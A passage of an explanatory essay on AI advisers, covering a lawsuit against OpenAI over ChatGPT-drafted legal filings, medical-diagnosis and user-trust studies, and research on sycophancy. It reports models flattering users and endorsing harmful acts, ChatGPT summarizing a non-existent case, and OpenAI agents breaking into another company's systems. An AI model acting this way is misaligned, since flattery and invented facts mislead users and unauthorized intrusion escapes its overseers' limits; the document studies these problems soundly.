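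The next alleged exchange looks much more like legal practice. Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to undo it, and ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b). The motion argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had received the agreement late and only then learned some of its terms. The first argument relied on the part of the rule that covers misconduct by an opposing party, although she was accusing her own lawyers.

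On 13 February 2025, the judge refused to reopen Dela Torre's case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By Nippon's count, she had followed her motion to reopen with 21 other motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. She had also begun a new lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March. In that case, Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof, though one document appears in both totals.

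One of these requests cited a 2013 decision, Carr v. Gateway, that does not exist at the citation given. ChatGPT summarized the same non-existent decision when asked about it. After the court gave Nippon's lawyer extra time because of injuries from an accident, Dela Torre asked the judge in another filing to make the lawyer prove he was hurt.

Nippon cites the phrasing, layout and icons of these papers, including a scales-of-justice symbol that ChatGPT also used, as evidence that ChatGPT drafted them all. Dela Torre described ChatGPT in a court filing as a tool for people without lawyers. This evidence makes it likely that she used ChatGPT heavily, but it cannot show who thought of each argument, which the chat logs could.

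Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

| Claim | What Nippon has to show | What Nippon alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, without justification, causing a loss | ChatGPT learned of the settlement from her and drafted the motion that broke it |
| Abuse of process | Someone used court procedures improperly and for an ulterior purpose | Dela Torre filed papers to harass Nippon, and OpenAI aided and abetted her |
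| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | ChatGPT gave her legal advice, did legal research and drafted court papers |

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and its lawyers' fees in the new case. It also wants a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois law, and court orders barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in the state. It has not sued Dela Torre herself (National Law Review, *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise*, 2026).

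Nippon's claim of unlicensed practice rests on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which no "person" may practise law without a licence from the state's Supreme Court. Offenders are guilty of contempt of court. Nippon did not rely on the state's 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls that Act the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice.

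### OpenAI's defence and Nippon's replies

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argues first that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also called it "a helpful tool and research aid" that improves access to justice. Kalish accuses the company of taking inconsistent positions. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a law textbook is also useful without having any skill. But Nippon has sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and a corporation is legally a person. The harder question is whether a company practises law by selling access to a program that writes legal advice.

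Interfering with a contract requires knowing about the contract and intending to cause its breach. OpenAI's second argument is that a program that predicts likely words can do neither. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cites legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize in ways that the law associates with intent. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome.

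Nippon Life also cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely predict words. The account is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not show that anyone there knew about one woman's settlement in Illinois. Nippon describes OpenAI's monitoring only in general terms and names no employee who read her chats. A commentator in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, thinks the claim will probably fail unless the court accepts that OpenAI's intention for users to rely on ChatGPT for legal work meets the intent requirement.

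The dates also weaken the allegation that ChatGPT induced the breach. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and by Nippon's own account she began using ChatGPT for legal help around 7 January. Nippon is more persuasive when it argues that someone with no legal training and injured hands could not have produced so many filings without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's third argument is that users are responsible for how they use its product. The company says that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her cases had to decide whether her arguments were proper. It adds that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Kalish points out, however, that only the litigant has the right to act without a licence. A friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly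 have broken the law.

Nippon treats OpenAI's usage rules as evidence against the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, although it had long known that people used ChatGPT for legal work. Kahana and the *National Law Review* date the change to October 2024. The year matters because a rule introduced in October 2025 could not have warned Dela Torre when she started filing in January.

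The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. At this stage the judge has to assume that Nippon's factual allegations are true, so a ruling would decide whether they amount to a valid claim but not whether ChatGPT did what Nippon says. If Nippon won the order it seeks against practising law in Illinois, someone would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse. Kahana doubts that a judge is well placed to do this.

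### The purpose of unauthorized-practice laws

In the first half of the nineteenth century, many American states let almost anyone practise law. Kalish mentions an 1842 New Hampshire law that gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise, and Indiana's 1851 constitution, which gave it to every voter. But in Robb v. Smith (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a court paper because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The judges said the state's licensing law protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

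Lawyers later took on more work outside the courtroom, such as drafting documents for business deals, and corporations began to compete with them for it. Illinois banned corporations from practicing law during this period. Kahana takes the definition of legal practice from a 1931 case in which the Illinois State Bar Association took action against a bank.

The same argument has since recurred with new products. Markovich (2026) traces it from self-help books to LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, and then to generative AI. In 1967 New York's highest court overturned a ban on *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer. The court accepted that a book written for the general public does not advise any particular person. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, and the state's legislature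 then exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Berman recounts both events in *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*.

Lucian Pera, a legal ethics expert whom Berman quotes, thinks AI stays within what is allowed because anyone, "or, in this case, anything", can dispense legal information. He is right about an AI system that only explains the law. But a chatbot can also answer a particular person's question about a particular dispute, which Dacey's book could not do.

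Supporters usually justify these laws as protecting the public from incompetent advice and the courts from badly prepared cases. Critics reply that the laws also protect lawyers' incomes by keeping out cheaper competitors. A Thomson Reuters article describes efforts to regulate AI legal services as a constraint on the market, and questions why state bar associations are considering rules before anyone has shown harm. The laws can discourage a company even if no court ever rules on what it does. Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute resolution company, said in a Thomson Reuters webinar that he left one market immediately after a state bar sent him a warning letter.

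These critics have interests too. The laws targeted Rule's company, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers. Regulating before harm occurs is also normal, since licensing always does so, as when it bars untrained people from performing surgery. A rule can raise lawyers' incomes and still protect the public, so the motives of bar associations matter less than whether people do better with unlicensed help or with no help.

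For many people, the alternative to AI advice is no help. According to Pierga, people representing themselves brought half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, and many people go without a lawyer because they cannot afford one. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT appeared. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown University whom Pierga interviewed, thinks that AI on balance gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. It can help them make arguments in the form courts expect.

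Perlin also warns that AI can produce convincing work that is wrong, and the user often bears the consequences. A Missouri appeals court ordered one self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and another in Michigan had to pay $2,900. In January 2026, a federal appeals court declined to punish a man suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter".

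Dela Torre is a poor example of the person this argument is meant to help. She had a lawyer who had already given her the right answer, though Kahana calls her "in practical terms, unrepresented". A better example is a tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer and needs to know whether the landlord's notice is valid. Explaining the rules on notices may not be enough, because the tenant still has to work out whether the landlord's notice complies with them. If an AI system can judge that reliably, a ban on applying the law to individual cases withholds the help the tenant most needs.

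The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports American courts, argues that differing state rules are a serious barrier to such tools. It proposes, among other things, that states permit vetted tools. Kahana has suggested a similar approach since 2012, in which an outside body would check legal software before release, much as Apple reviews apps. Vetting would be slower and more expensive than the label that Texas requires, but it would require someone to check the quality of the answers before people relied on them.

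## Checking whether the advice is accurate and whether users can tell

Someone vetting an AI adviser would want to know how often it is right compared with the professionals it might replace, and how often its users reach the right answer. Medicine has some of the best evidence on both because doctors can often later establish what was wrong with a patient.

### Accuracy compared with doctors

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses illnesses by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

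*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation, which consists of 304 exercises based on published cases. Each starts with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. The doctor or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

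A language model with access to the full case file answers these requests, revealing a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file lacks a requested result, the model invents a plausible one, because replying "not available" revealed which tests were irrelevant. A second model scores the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, since treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

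Doctors checked the language model that supplied the evidence and the one that marked the answers. None of the 508 replies they reviewed from the first model leaked the diagnosis. They also re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the second model on five, usually because they thought it had been too strict.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. In the 2025 version, the panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases by itself, with visits and tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case. As part of MAI-DxO, it reached 85.5% at a slightly lower cost, or 79.9% at $2,397. The choice of model affected accuracy even more, since the older GPT-4o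 scored 49.3% by itself.

The doctors' scores depended heavily on their working conditions. The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that they scored only 22% on the hard cases without reference materials. It also relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. A family doctor would probably refer such a patient, so the 36% figure greatly understates what a hospital could do.

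Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study with a smaller gap. An OpenAI model given medical profiles and patient histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the AI was still well ahead. The two studies used different cases and scoring, but together they make it hard to argue that AI systems lack the medical knowledge to give good advice.

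However, neither study required the system to get the facts from a patient. A case file contains accurate answers to every question in clinical language, whereas a patient may forget a drug they take, understate how much they drink or describe vertigo as "feeling funny". Journals also select cases in which the patient had an interesting illness, so the hard cases cannot show how often MAI-DxO would alarm a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is planning a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

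A high score on medical questions is also weak evidence that an AI's legal or financial advice is accurate. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but lawyers may not agree on whether a tenant can leave a lease early until a judge rules, and most such disputes never reach a judge. Anyone testing the AI's answer would have to rely on a panel of lawyers, who may disagree.

When a question has no agreed answer, researchers often ask people to rate the advice. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, collected 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. They asked people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to rank replies without knowing who had written them. The raters placed replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy,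 so a model that does better on standard tests may not give advice that people like more. The study did not test whether the advice worked, and the human replies came from Reddit users, not professionals.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether members of the public could get good medical advice from a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of an illness and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or any other source they liked, usually a search engine.

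Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

Accuracy fell partly because users left things out. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the first message contained only some of the relevant facts. A missing detail can change the answer. For example, a headache that comes on within seconds may be a brain haemorrhage, while one that builds over hours is more likely to be a migraine.

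More information was lost after the model replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but about half of these correct suggestions never made it into the user's final answer. The models typically offered several possibilities, and users had to choose between them without knowing enough to tell which one fitted. Some users misread the reply or ignored the right suggestion.

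The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones should do better at some of this. In Microsoft's simulation, a system can only succeed if it asks for the right facts, and o3 did far better than GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. Users would also have less to misread if a system ended with one clear recommendation. But Bean and colleagues found that tests in which a language model played the patient did not predict how well real people would do. Developers should therefore measure how often users make the right decision rather than assume that a better model will fix the problem.

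### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

Users would be less exposed to wrong answers if they learned from experience which advisers to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn this.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

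Over the first four discussions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each discussion | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
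| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Students became more sceptical of an adviser that kept getting things wrong only if they learned the correct answer after each discussion. Without that feedback, they were as willing to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 3, students without feedback followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

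The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because the researchers made persuasion harder. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched made a mistake.

Feedback protected most students from the bad adviser, but it also had a drawback, since 67% of those with the good adviser accepted its first wrong answer. Their choice was reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people across the study gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The adviser's four correct answers in a row were therefore a better guide than the students' own certainty. Calibrated reliance means relying more on an accurate adviser, and people who do that will sometimes accept its mistakes.

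Participants noticed differences in the advisers' accuracy but often didn't act on them. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, they estimated that the always-right adviser made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three about equally often. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its last piece of advice. A user's statement that they take a chatbot's answers "with a pinch of salt" is therefore poor evidence that they rely on those answers any less.

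People's own knowledge protected them to some extent. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and looked at cases where people could not use an adviser's record to tell whether it was right. Among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People mostly seek advice on matters they are unsure about, where their knowledge protects them less.

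### How AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Over all five discussions, they ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% when it was a human. They already followed the AI more often in the first discussion, before either adviser had a track record. Among people who initially disagreed with their adviser, 83% of those advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. Trust in the AI started high and fell when feedback exposed its errors.

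The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. The researchers told them which answer to defend, and about half the time they had to argue against their own view. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The experiment shows that people find an AI system more convincing than a poorly informed stranger, but it did not test whether they would believe it over a solicitor.

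The experiments have other limits. The first three used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and a physics puzzle matters less than whether to stop taking a medicine. People with more at stake might check the answer elsewhere. The advisers were also trying to persuade, whereas a chatbot usually makes mistakes without being instructed to. Such mistakes might be easier to spot because they are not deliberately hidden, or harder because they are scattered among good answers.

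The exact percentages may not carry over to real advice. The effect of feedback is more dependable, because the researchers assigned it at random in Experiment 3 and got the same pattern as in the first two experiments. They did not test the older adults without feedback, so people with more experience of bad advice might do better than students.

### What makes people trust an answer before testing it

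Many British adults also say they trust AI answers. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 of them in December 2025. On legal matters, 69.0% trusted information from AI chatbots at least "somewhat", and 18.7% trusted it "very much". On health, the figures were 66.9% and 18.0%. Respondents trusted experts, online searches, and friends and family more.

These figures probably overstate trust among the British public. The respondents came from an online survey platform, and 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. People who used chatbots at least weekly had more than three times the odds of trusting them, so overrepresenting users inflates the trust figures. It is unclear whether using chatbots increases trust or whether people who already trust them use them more.

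People who trust experts more than AI may still not consult them. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose an available source they trust enough over a better one that is hard to reach. A tenant may think a solicitor is more reliable than a chatbot and still ask the chatbot, because it is free and available at midnight.

The way chatbots present their answers may add to this trust. Many now display steps such as "analysing" or "evaluating" before they reply. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these displays make a system look like an expert working through a problem, although the steps may not reflect how it produced the answer. Sometimes users see only a summary written by a smaller model. The paper reports no experiment of its own and acknowledges that displayed reasoning does not always make people defer more.

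It does cite relevant experiments on other kinds of explanation. In one set, Xu and colleagues asked laypeople and primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions with AI help. Explanations made the laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. But doctors can be swayed too. In another study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

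Experiment 3 in Jones and colleagues makes a more direct comparison, between students who discussed the question and students who saw only a message from an "LLM Assistant" that gave its answer without reasons. On the last question, where the AI was always wrong, 42% of those who had a conversation switched to its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message. The conversations included more than reasons, so the gap cannot be attributed to explanations alone.

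Discussion could also expose errors. In the earlier rounds without feedback, students who disagreed with the AI switched 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Students who saw only the AI's answer were not similarly more likely to switch when it was right. Users can therefore test the AI's reasons, but only if they know enough or have something to check them against. Few people seem to check. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the sources.

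### Advice whose outcome comes late or never

Students in these experiments were helped by immediate, reliable feedback on each answer. People who get professional advice seldom receive such feedback. Someone who asks how to invest a pension may wait twenty years for the result, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times. Luck can also hide a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they can leave early and the landlord doesn't object, the tenant will think the advice was good.

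Some mistakes are especially hard for users to learn from, because following the advice prevents the event that would have exposed the mistake. For example, a person who drops a valid claim because a chatbot called it hopeless will probably never find out that they could have won.

Even if users always found out whether the advice was right, most would be slow to learn how reliable a system is. Suppose a user has one of two systems, equally likely beforehand, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%. After one correct answer, the chance that the user has the better system rises from 50% to only 56%. After five correct answers in a row, it is still only 78%, and few people make five wills or leave five leases.

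A developer or an independent tester can learn much faster by pooling results. Over 1,000 questions with known answers, the better system would get about 900 right and the worse one about 700, a clear difference. The tests would need to cover each field separately and, as the Oxford trial showed, score users' decisions as well as the model's answers. For advice with slow results, the developer or tester could also contact users months or years later to ask what happened.

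A user's good experience with a chatbot is weak evidence that its next answer on a legal or medical question is right. Checking a date or the wording of a clause will catch some errors, but it won't reveal that the chatbot failed to ask about an important document.

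## Testing whether the advice changes with what the user wants to hear

A chatbot that can work out the right answer may still give a user the answer they hope for instead. The user is unlikely to notice, because they don't see the answer they would have received if they had sounded less hopeful. A tester can ask the question both ways and compare the answers.

### How training produces sycophancy

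Sycophancy can begin with the people who rate a model's answers during RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing ratings in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A rater with no legal training may not know which of two answers about a contract is right, but can easily tell which one the user would rather read.

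The reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, then gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores. Training the chatbot on those scores can turn this small preference into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens.

Suppose a user wrongly believes they can reopen a settled case. Before training on raters' preferences, the model agrees with such users 30% of the time and corrects them the other 70%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores. If β is 1, the model will agree with the user 39% of the time. If β is 5, it will agree 76% of the time, even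 though raters only mildly preferred the agreeing answer.

The same training would reduce sycophancy if raters preferred corrections. With a 60% preference for the correcting answer and β at 5, the model would agree with the user 5% of the time. If raters preferred agreement, training would still change little when the model already gave the right answer almost every time. A model that agreed with the user once in 1,000 answers before training would do so about 8 times in 1,000 afterwards.

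Sycophancy should therefore be worse when the model is less sure of the answer, as it may be on legal questions. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites some evidence for this, from a study in which users who claimed expertise asserted wrong answers. Models adopted those answers more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

The example assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score. In practice, scores vary. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, agreement often earned higher scores, and the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score during training.

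OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company partly blamed the weight it had given to short-term feedback such as users' thumbs-up ratings. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy.

Cheng and Reshidi offer another explanation, in which nobody rewards agreement. In their mathematical model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on every subject as it is on the subjects the company advertises. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, they are less likely to catch mistakes that match their existing views, so the company does best by shifting some answers towards those views. If users checked every answer equally often, the company would do best by exaggerating instead.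 The argument is purely theoretical, but it gives users a reason to check welcome answers as carefully as unwelcome ones.

### Why a sycophantic answer is worth less

An adviser's agreement is informative only if the adviser would have disagreed with someone who had a weaker case. Suppose half the people who ask whether they can reopen a settlement have good grounds. An independent lawyer says yes to 90% of those with good grounds and to 10% of those without, so 90% of the people who get a yes have good grounds.

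Suppose a sycophantic chatbot answers yes to 99% of people with good grounds and 60% of those without. If the two groups are the same size, its yes is right only 62% of the time (0.99/1.59), while its no is right 98% of the time (0.40/0.41). Users should therefore take bad news from it very seriously and be doubtful about good news, but people seem to trust an AI system more when it agrees with them.

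### How sycophancy affects users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 language models with human judgements and found that, on average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. Their October 2025 preprint of the same title lists the models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

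This average combines three sets of questions. In 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher (probably percentage points, since the paper's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate). The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The last set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

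The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. The models could reply only that the poster was or was not at fault, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The test included no posts in which the poster was in the right, so it cannot distinguish a model that favours users from one that judges quarrels badly. The advice questions are better evidence, although their rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which left only 885 of the 3,027 replies for the typical model. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

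The choice of human baseline is also disputable. The human replies came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who had no personal stake in the outcome. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single baseline is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. A disinterested outsider is still a reasonable standard for professional advice.

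Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, they spent eight rounds chatting about a real conflict from their own lives. The table shows how the ratings of people who received the supportive replies differed from those of people who received the critical ones:

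| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

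Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that did not vary how replies were labelled, they trusted the supportive AI 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants trusted replies less when the researchers labelled them as coming from an AI, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much. Telling users that their adviser is an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from sycophancy.

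Stanford University (2026) reports that participants could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, and suggests that the AI's neutral, academic language may be one reason. For example, when a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model replied that their actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

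A sycophantic chatbot may be more persuasive when it sounds like a sober professional than when it gushes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the AI was also very friendly, because users found the combination inauthentic. Similarly, in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone reduced people's extra trust in the supportive AI's integrity.

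### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points. The average rate in conversations on all other subjects, which include health, law and money, was therefore about 7%.

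These figures suggest that sycophancy is less common in professional advice than in advice about quarrels. However, the grader was a version of Claude that checked for signs such as excessive praise and unwillingness to push back. It did not compare Claude's answers with those a less hopeful user would have received on the same facts. Even infrequent sycophancy can also do serious harm in medical advice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that models gave more false medical information when they deferred to users.

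Developers can reduce sycophancy through training. Anthropic wrote relationship scenarios based on the ways users push back and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, but Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships or health. Claude sometimes endorsed elaborate stories of persecution and sometimes called people "toxic" or "narcissistic".

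Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. They also tested a reward model, which sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Only some users leave feedback, and these risks include more than sycophancy, but the results support the concern that a developer who trains a model on users' approval will reward some answers that harm those users.

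### Evidence that AI advice helps anyway

Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a stock fund, and choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

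The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

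The chatbot probably helped because even its slanted advice contained useful facts, and nearly four in ten of its considerations went against the participant. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. Someone asking a chatbot about a serious illness for the first time may be less able to make that allowance. Even users who expect flattery cannot tell whether it changed a particular answer.

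Accuracy improved slightly, and the narrower gap is not in itself an improvement, because a person who wants to give half their money to a stranger does not necessarily make a better decision by giving less.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that opposed it. They didn't include a group without AI advice or a neutral AI, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Suppose a tenant would read a lease correctly 60% of the time alone, 70% with a sycophantic chatbot and 80% with a candid one. The sycophantic chatbot would help this tenant, but its sycophancy would make its advice worse than the candid chatbot's.

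The studies agree about the effect of making a chatbot more sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 77% of the considerations raised by the more sycophantic chatbot supported the participant, and that chatbot barely narrowed the gap. Participants found it slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Perhaps people like an adviser who is mostly on their side but become suspicious of one who rarely objects. If so, competition may not make chatbots ever more sycophantic, but it may not make them independent either. All 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, some released in 2026, favoured the user's leaning, with no clear trend since 2024.

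The subject of the advice matters too. A tax estimate has a correct answer that few people feel strongly about, whereas people in a quarrel care a great deal about being in the right. Many professional questions have a correct answer but are asked by someone who badly wants a particular one, as when a patient asks whether a lump is cancerous.

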